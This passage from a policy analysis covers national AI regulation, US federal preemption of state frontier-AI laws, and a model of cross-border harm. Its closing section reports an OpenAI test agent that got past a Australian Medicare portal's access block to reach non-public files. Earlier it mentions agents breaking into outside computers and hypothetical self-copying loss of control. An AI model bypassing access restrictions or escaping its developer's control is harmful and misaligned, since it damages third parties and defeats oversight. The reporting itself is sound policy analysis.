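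The penalties are weak. Article 43 limits fines to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Larkfield, the imaginary developer with revenue of $650 million, takes in that much in about 16 minutes. The law is also meant to promote the Korean AI industry. But it created new duties while competing governments were relaxing theirs, which is hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom.

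Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, contains no fines. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures on AI, and Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance. Japan had no binding frontier rules to weaken, so it fails the first condition. But the act's basic principles include making Japanese industry more competitive internationally. The lack of fines may reflect regulatory chill or a long-standing Japanese preference for guidance over penalties. Britain has not passed a law on frontier AI either, though its reasons are harder to attribute to competition with any rival.

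China has softened some rules and added others. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, from July 2023, were less strict than the draft published three months earlier. As Abiri explains, officials dropped a general requirement to get a licence in advance and an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate. The second change looks like a correction of a flaw in the draft. The final rules still required security assessments, algorithm filings and respect for "core socialist values". Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its AI firms a short-term advantage. Outsiders can only infer whether that was the motive, because they can't see how Chinese officials make decisions.

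Since then China has mostly added rules. Companies had registered 346 generative AI services with the authorities by March 2025, and a requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Many of China's requirements concern political content, so they may do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. But they show that a government can compete hard in AI and still keep the rules it cares about. It is unclear whether other governments care enough about safety to keep safety rules while they compete.

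### Does dropping rules buy a lead?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are wrong: that a faster country can turn its speed into a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of rushing.

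His best-known evidence concerns the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the top American model's rating was 9.3% above the best Chinese model's in January 2024. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%. (At ratings of around 1,300, this means voters went from preferring the American model about two thirds of the time to about 53% of the time.) On two standard tests, the gap fell even faster over 2024:

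| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating, January 2024 to February 2025 | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH, a set of competition problems, end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |

This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to the rapid spread of AI knowledge. Companies publish their models, researchers change jobs, and each level of ability becomes cheaper to reach. For example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

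The test scores exaggerate the convergence, because the best models on both sides were getting close to full marks on MMLU, and models that score alike on an easy test may differ a lot on a harder one. More recent figures suggest a wider gap. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, with 58 points. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, about a fifth lower but ahead of the other openly published models in its comparison. Unpublished Chinese models might do better. The index isn't comparable with Abiri's figures, but his picture of near-parity now looks out of date.

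His underlying claim may still be right. The top score on the same index had been 53 on 7 September, so American developers had gained five points in about three weeks. If progress is that fast, a 12-point lead could represent months rather than years.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption, that rules slow developers down, is more mixed. He cites a review of 58 studies on environmental regulation and innovation, and notes that the typical American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. The drug review example mainly shows that an agency works faster when it has good funding and deadlines. He also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but it concerns a different industry, digital assets, where 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. He accepts that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank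 Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

His two arguments are also in tension, because if leads last only a few months, a rule that delays a model by that long can decide who is ahead. Abiri mentions that Baidu's ERNIE chatbot waited about six months for a Chinese security assessment. The case against the Regulation Sacrifice therefore depends mostly on the third assumption, about whether being briefly ahead is worth the danger.

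He concedes that a year's lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as the ability to secure critical infrastructure, but he expects the opposite. He thinks a rush without rules makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later helps people build biological weapons, and eventually leads companies to deploy systems they can't control. But a critic could use his point about speed to argue that if rivals will build the same dangerous model a few months later, strict rules in one country may only change who builds it first. The best reply is that catching up is easier than leading, so rivals that copy the leader's methods slow down when the leader does. This reply becomes weaker as Chinese developers make more discoveries of their own.

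### The case that strict rules cost too much

Wooster (2026) makes the opposing case in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, written for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 engineers working for a year. American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's data protection law while providing only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

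Filling in forms takes engineers' time away from building models, so this argument must be partly right. Companies make a similar argument on their own behalf. According to Abiri, OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that burdensome state rules could hurt the country's competitiveness and national security, and Google warned of the costs of misguided regulation.

But Wooster's figures are about competition and privacy law, so they are weak evidence of what safety tests would cost. The number of hours comes from the CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for Meta, and 355 engineers is a small number for a company with tens of thousands of employees. The share of fines would suggest unfairness only if American companies broke the law no more often than others and handled no more data about Europeans. DeepSeek's gain in market share followed the release of a cheap and capable model, which seems a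 more likely cause than European paperwork.

Wooster also claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, which is hard to reconcile with their security assessments and Baidu's six-month wait. Her argument is strongest on delay. Losing a month before a release matters more to a frontier developer than the salaries of a few hundred engineers, but neither side has measured how long a frontier safety law delays a release. The new American state laws mostly require documents and reports, so they probably cause little delay. A law that required months of outside testing would be a fairer test of her argument.

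### After the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests and training. The news came too late to influence the EU's Omnibus, which had its final vote on 29 June. It came well before the G20 meeting, but every member still endorsed the Carolina Principles.

The European Commission responded cautiously. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials outside Brussels in September to prepare a speech on the EU's priorities for 2027, and that AI dominated the agenda. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's new AI chief and the chair of Siemens, described how Europe could profit from the technology, while others raised safety concerns. The AI Office began using its powers on schedule, but by early December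 there was no sign of a proposal to bring the postponed rules forward.

No major government had responded to the summer's incidents by imposing a new legal duty on frontier developers, although the mood had clearly changed and some of the companies were asking for regulation. The White House accord of late September was voluntary, and British MPs were still waiting for their bill.

The Grok scandal led to an EU ban much faster, in less than a year. The victims were easy to identify, the harm was easy to understand, and no government wanted to lead in making such images. An AI agent that breaks into a server has fewer obvious victims, and governments want their own companies to have the abilities that make it dangerous. It may also be too early to expect a law on such agents, since even the Grok ban took about six months to get through Parliament.

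| Case | Rule weakened or dropped? | Foreign rival given as a reason? | More than a repair? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, China | Yes, with no replacement | Fits, though party politics may explain it |
| EU delay of high-risk rules, 2026 | Yes, by 12 to 16 months | Competitiveness, with no country named | Partly; standards were late | Ambiguous |
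| EU ban on sexual deepfakes, 2026 | No, stricter | No | Not applicable | Doesn't fit |
| US order on voluntary testing, June 2026 | No, but weaker than the draft | Yes, the American lead | Unclear | Ambiguous; possible chill |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | No change in law | Competitiveness | Not applicable | Doesn't fit; closer to trade policy |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | No, new duties with small fines | No | Not applicable | Doesn't fit |
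| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | No earlier rule to weaken | Competitiveness is among its aims | Not applicable | Ambiguous; possible chill |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes, compared with the draft | Not officially; scholars infer it | Partly | Ambiguous |
| China's labelling rules, 2025 | No, stricter | No | Not applicable | Doesn't fit |

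## National floors and ceilings in the United States

Unlike the United States and China, the US states have a government above them that can stop them from undercutting each other. Congress can pass a single law for all the states, and under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. It can stop states from competing with weak rules, or it can eliminate the strictest rules they have.

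### What a floor and a ceiling do

Suppose three US states have AI laws with a strictness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and Congress sets a national standard of 0.5. If the standard is a floor, companies must meet it everywhere, but a state can still demand more. If it is a ceiling, no state can demand more than 0.5, and companies in the first state must meet 0.5 only if the federal law also imposes duties on them directly.

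| National rule | First US state | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ceiling of 0.5, with federal duties at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling of 0.5, without federal duties | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ban on US states' AI laws, without federal duties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier model of two competing countries, each chose a strictness of 0.7 when both would have been better off at 0.9. If two US states were in that position, a national floor of 0.9 would solve the problem, while a floor of 0.5 would change nothing. A ceiling of 0.5 would push both down to 0.5 and leave each 0.06 worse off, three times their loss from competition.

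A ceiling can also affect people in places that never wanted a strict law. If a developer builds one model for the whole country and follows the strictest law everywhere, all three US states get 0.8 under the floor and 0.5 under the ceiling.

Congress has set both floors and ceilings, sometimes in the same field. Federal clean air law sets a floor for factories, but it stops US states other than California from writing their own emission standards for new cars.

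### From the Senate vote to the FTC

The first serious attempt at AI preemption would have blocked state laws without adding federal safety duties, as in the last row of the table. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Supporters put the ban in a large budget bill and later tied it to federal broadband money. The revised text seemed to put only an extra $500 million at stake, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that it probably applied to the entire $42.5 billion programme.

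Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban and then turned against it, saying Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge US states' AI laws in court. He also told the commerce secretary to list the laws that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

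An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't repeal a US state's law, so this one works through lawsuits and money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days. The order hasn't stopped states from legislating. Illinois passed its frontier law seven months after the order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the CCIA, a technology trade group, asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

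On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". As Lennett describes it, Congress would override US states' AI laws that impose undue burdens or work against the national strategy for AI dominance. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, control over where companies build data centres, and rules for their own use of AI. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. In the table's terms, this would be a ceiling with a low standard, though nobody can say how low until Congress writes the law.

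By then, Blackburn was sponsoring her own bill, which combined preemption with protections for children and artists. This fits her 2025 complaint that Congress would block state laws before it had passed any of its own.

The FTC tried a different legal route, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement that Trump's order required. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that customers expect AI systems to give accurate answers, so a company that makes its system's answers less accurate to comply with a state law may be deceiving them. States can't require what federal law forbids, so on this theory federal law would override the state law.

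The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) weakens the agency's own theory by accepting that a company may avoid deceiving anyone if it truthfully describes what its model aims to do. Such a company could obey both laws, which would leave little conflict between them. The digital rights group EFF (2026) adds that the FTC can't preempt AI laws that Congress hasn't displaced. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the statement would also be guidance, not a rule. Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect the frontier laws, because they require documents and reports and don't require a developer to change a model's answers.

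### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft of a bill. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned a floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators also opposed the block on state laws.

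The two then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and an introduction date of 23 July.

If passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be stricter than any US state's frontier law in several ways. A federal official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a firm has complied. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order the developer to stop using it. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke it wilfully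 could go to prison.

In return, Section 9(b) would stop US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside those three areas. These protections matter because the bill gives employees no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

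"New" could refer to duties that a state creates after the federal act passes, in which case the laws of California, New York and Illinois would stand. It could also refer to any duty that the federal act doesn't already impose. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supports the second reading, since it describes the clause as aimed at those three laws. But Section 9 doesn't name them, and a court would start with the text of the act.

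On the second reading, the ceiling would cover more companies than the federal duties. Section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations would have no duties under the federal act, and no US state could make it disclose catastrophic risks or report incidents. The federal official could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could close this gap.

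Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could fall into a similar gap. The bill counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Larkfield spends $300 million a year, its total is $900 million, so it doesn't qualify as large. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but no federal rule would require it to have a safety framework or an audit. On the second reading, New York and Illinois could no longer require a framework or an audit either.

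The bill could also preempt US states' laws before federal requirements replace them. Large developers would get at least a year after the act became law to publish a framework, but Section 9 sets no delay for preemption. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until the federal replacements are ready (Capitol Releases). Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, complained in December that a three-year freeze "is a lifetime in AI", but that limit comes from the June draft. The July bill would preempt state laws in fewer areas, but with no end date.

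On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would turn Section 9(b) into a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws would survive if they were more protective than the federal act. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

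A floor of this kind needs a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal act requires one audit a year by an auditor with full access, and a US state requires two by an auditor with less access. Judges could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and developers could dispute the result of either method in court. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting states add duties without removing any federal ones.

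| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on US states' AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | Would have blocked them with no federal standard |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force | Lawsuits and withheld money |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Request to Congress | Ceiling, standard unspecified |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Three-year ceiling on development rules |
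| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | Proposed guidance | Claims that some are already void |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill text, not passed | Ceiling in three areas, no end date |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Summary and press reports only | Floor |

### Colorado replaces its law

While Congress debated, some US states weakened or abandoned their own plans. Colorado's 2024 Act was the first broad US state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. xAI sued over it, and the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit against it on 24 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Twenty days later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety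 and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast).

Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, so nobody forced it to. Federal pressure is still a plausible cause, because Trump's order had singled out the Colorado Act, the lawsuit threatened it directly, and broadband money was at risk. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The Act was due to take effect at the end of June, so legislators who wanted to change it had to act that spring anyway.

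Some of the doubts about the Act also predated the federal pressure. When Polis signed the original version in May 2024, he told legislators that he had reservations about its effect on the industry and wanted them to improve it. They had postponed it once, months before Trump's order. This suggests that industry complaints and the governor's own views would probably have led legislators to cut back the Act in some way even without federal pressure.

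Colorado's rewrite of the Act is harder to call a correction based on experience, because the Act had never been in force and the state had no record of which duties worked. Legislators can sensibly fix a badly drafted law before it takes effect, but removing testing requirements goes further than clarifying them.

There is little sign that Colorado was competing with other US states for firms. Some employers could have moved jobs elsewhere, and politicians may have worried about this, but no public evidence shows that another state's weaker law prompted the change. Industry complaints and federal pressure seem to have led to the rewrite, though it is hard to estimate how much each contributed. The FTC's July statement criticised the revised law as well.

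### Utah's bill dies

Utah's HB 286 is a clearer case of federal pressure. Fiefia's bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

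White House opposition explains the timing of the bill's failure better than anything else does. A Republican administration had written to a Republican Senate leader about a bill that had met no opposition in committee. But the letter doesn't prove that the White House caused the bill to fail. Only about one in nine of the AI bills that US state legislators introduced in 2025 became law, so most fail without such a letter. Private lobbying may also have played a part.

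Utah's bill was a case of regulatory chill. Competition between US states explains very little of what happened. The largest developers already had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents in California, so Utah's bill would have added only modest costs, and a developer couldn't have escaped it by moving to Nevada. A correction isn't a plausible explanation either, because the bill never became law. Fiefia didn't suffer for proposing it, and in June he beat a sitting Utah senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

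In both cases the visible pressure came from the federal government and industry, so an agreement between US states not to undercut each other would have protected neither law. Competition between countries may still have mattered indirectly, because the White House wants to override state laws partly to stay ahead of other countries in AI. Worry about China could therefore have helped to defeat a bill in Utah.

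### The interstate commerce limit

The dormant Commerce Clause also limits US states, even when Congress hasn't acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long read this as restricting what states can do on their own. A state generally can't favour its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Trump's task force could use this doctrine against state AI laws.

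The best precedent for defenders of the frontier laws is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very tight pens, and from their offspring. Farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, and pork producers argued that California was regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, and all nine justices refused to treat a law as almost automatically invalid because it has effects elsewhere. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so the case doesn't settle every future dispute.

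Like the pork law, California's frontier law affects production outside California by regulating sales inside it. It also treats Californian and outside developers alike, and many of the largest are Californian. Its paperwork costs little compared with their revenue. A challenge would be more likely to succeed against a law that controlled models never used in the state that passed it, or against two laws that gave developers contradictory orders. The three frontier laws seem to do neither.

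Congress can also let states pass laws that would otherwise violate this limit, if it says so clearly. Depending on its wording, a federal floor could therefore protect stricter state laws from both preemption and Commerce Clause lawsuits.

### One market or fifty experiments

Supporters of a ceiling argue that the United States is a single market for AI. If a developer follows California's law everywhere, Californian legislators are in effect deciding for people in Ohio who can't vote them out. If each state has its own law, companies face different definitions and duties. Matt Schruers of the CCIA warns that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too hard. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, made a national security argument, saying America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty different laws, according to MeriTalk's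 *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

A better national security argument is that the federal government is more capable than the states. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already works with several leading developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Federal agencies also have intelligence about foreign attackers and weapons that Illinois will never have. A national emergency order could stop a dangerous model in every state at once.

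Opponents reply that no federal frontier law exists to replace US states' laws, so blocking those laws now would trade existing duties for ones Congress might never pass. They also want states to be able to act when Congress is slow, as Carson argued against the June draft. Under a federal ceiling, California or New York could not respond to a new danger in the covered areas until Congress changed the law. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest existing state protections and would leave courts to resolve direct contradictions between federal and state law.

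The case for experimentation is somewhat weaker for frontier laws because their effects are hard to compare. The stronger reason to keep states involved is that a future administration could weaken the federal requirements or decline to enforce them, as Trump did away with Biden's reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but they couldn't restore a requirement that federal officials had weakened.

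National security and a single market are good reasons for a strong federal law, but weaker reasons for a ceiling, since federal agencies could test models and issue emergency orders while Illinois kept its audits. A ceiling would mainly spare developers extra paperwork, which is a small burden for companies of this size. Accepting a ceiling might still be worthwhile if Congress could not pass a strong federal law without one. Suppose three US states had laws with strictness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and Congress set both the floor and the ceiling at 0.7. The strictest state's standard would fall by 0.1, while the other two would rise by 0.5 and 0.2. A ceiling of 0.5 would be much worse, particularly if developers had been following the strictest law everywhere.

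### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, which improves the chances that Congress will set a floor rather than a ceiling. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

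Passing a floor will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even if all the Democrats voted together, they would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both chambers. He has asked for a law that limits US states, while Trahan's revision would protect the strictest of them. H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce any new version as a new bill.

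At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect the president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive (Keith).

US states may act sooner. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Apparently, no court had yet ruled in favour of the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory by the end of November. The frontier laws of New York and Illinois are due to take effect in January 2027, and no federal statute overrides them.

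## Why harm from unaligned AI escapes domestic law

If an AI model that a Californian company is testing damages a computer in Ohio, Congress and the federal courts have authority over both states. If it damages a computer in Australia, no legislature has authority over both the company and the victim.

How much the other country can do about the damage depends on how it arrives.

### Four ways across a border

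The most ordinary way for harm to cross a border is through a sale. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of those systems come from American or Chinese companies. If a developer releases an update with a hidden fault, hospitals and banks in fifty countries could receive it on the same day. But a sale also gives the buyer's government some power over the seller. Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 put pressure on OpenAI because the company wanted Italian customers. This power shrinks as a country comes to depend on the product, because a ban then hurts its own hospitals and banks. Dependence also puts the country's access at risk. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee recorded evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions, even in close allies,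 can affect access to advanced models.

AI agents can cause harm abroad without being sold. An agent running on a server in Texas can contact websites anywhere in the world, and a website's owner may have no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI is visiting. In October 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency warned of new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. Rules on sales do little to prevent such harm, since a model under test may not be on sale anywhere.

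Model weights can also cross a border when someone steals them or the developer publishes them. The British MPs who called for an AI bill in November heard that some models can't reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely, according to Society for Computers & Law. The developer's government has one company to regulate before publication, but afterwards every government has to deal with whoever downloaded the model, including people who have removed its safeguards.

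The last way harm can escape domestic law is through large-scale loss of control, in which an AI system keeps acting against its developer's wishes, perhaps after copying itself onto computers in many countries. Nothing like this is known to have happened. If it did, there might be no seller to ban or operator to fine. A government could order data centres in its own territory to shut down any copies, but copies elsewhere would keep running.

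In all four cases, the developer's own government is in the best position to prevent the harm, and much of the benefit of prevention goes to people in other countries.

### Harm abroad in the two-country model

The earlier model of two competing countries left out harm that crosses borders. To include it, suppose that each country also suffers when the other's law is weak. The welfare of country i becomes:

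Wᵢ = g(sⱼ − sᵢ) − c·sᵢ − (h/2)(1 − sᵢ)² − (e/2)(1 − sⱼ)²

The last term is new, and e measures how much harm country j's AI does in country i. The other values stay at g = 0.2, c = 0.1 and h = 1.

Country i still compares the cost to itself of a slightly stricter law, g + c, with the harm the law prevents at home, h(1 − sᵢ). The new term contains only sⱼ, so country i can't change it by changing its own law. The harm country i does abroad appears only in country j's welfare. Each country therefore still chooses 0.7, however large e is.

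If the countries choose together, they count the harm in both places:

- (h + e)(1 − s) = c
- s = 1 − c/(h + e)

When AI does as much harm abroad as at home, e is 1 and the best joint standard rises from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. When it does nine times as much harm abroad, the best joint standard is 1 − 0.1/10 = 0.99.

| Harm abroad (e) | Each country acting alone | Countries choosing together | Each country's loss from acting alone | The same loss without competition (g = 0) |
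|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.4205 | 0.0405 |

A value of 9 isn't extreme if country j stands for the rest of the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if an American model helped start a pandemic that spread evenly, more than 20 people would die abroad for every American who died.

The last column shows that spillovers cause a loss even when countries don't compete. Each country would then choose a standard of 0.9, which is right for its own citizens but too low for all countries together. The loss is much larger when competition and spillovers combine. With e at 9, each country loses 0.02 from competition alone and 0.04 from spillovers alone, but 0.42 from both together, about seven times the sum. This is because harm grows faster and faster as a law gets weaker, and competition pushes standards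 down to a level where each further cut does a lot of damage, most of it abroad.

A country that raises its safety standard alone can end up worse off while other countries benefit. Suppose e is 9 and country A raises its standard from 0.7 to 0.99 while country B stays at 0.7. A ends up 0.04 worse off and B 0.46 better off. A's citizens bear the burden of making B safer and are still exposed to harm from B's weak law.

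Real governments are less selfish than the model assumes. They don't want to harm their allies, and the US government presumably cares what the Australian government thinks of it. But politicians answer mainly to their own voters, so the model probably predicts the direction of the error correctly.

Experts see a similar mismatch within societies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study compares groups of people, not countries, but a border makes the mismatch worse because an Australian can't vote for the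 government that regulates OpenAI.

### One weak law among many

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so raising the others doesn't help. In a weakest-link problem like this, the least careful member determines how safe the whole group is.

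Every country with AI developers adds some risk, so AI isn't a pure weakest-link problem, but one careless country can account for most of the total. Suppose nine countries each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that harms all ten, and the tenth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95), or about 5.9%.

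| What changes | Chance of a catastrophe each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.9% |
| The nine careful countries halve their risk | 5.4% |
| The nine careful countries eliminate their risk | 5.0% |
| The careless country halves its risk | 3.4% |

If one country in ten is careless about AI, moderate care there could do more good than perfect laws in the other nine. Those nine would do better to spend their effort persuading the tenth to be more careful.

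Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems. The owner of the lowest stretch of a flood wall knows that nobody else can make up for it, so free-riding is less tempting than it is for most shared goods. This reasoning works if that owner loses as much as anyone from a flood and gains nothing by leaving the wall low. A country that attracts AI business with a weak law does gain something, so it has less reason to strengthen it.

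### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. One website it tried was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and reached non-public files.

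The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. The government was angrier about how long it took to find out. Documents that a minister gave Parliament in November supply most of the dates:

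| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent reaches the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
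| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

Australia heard nothing about the breach for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have given notice much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

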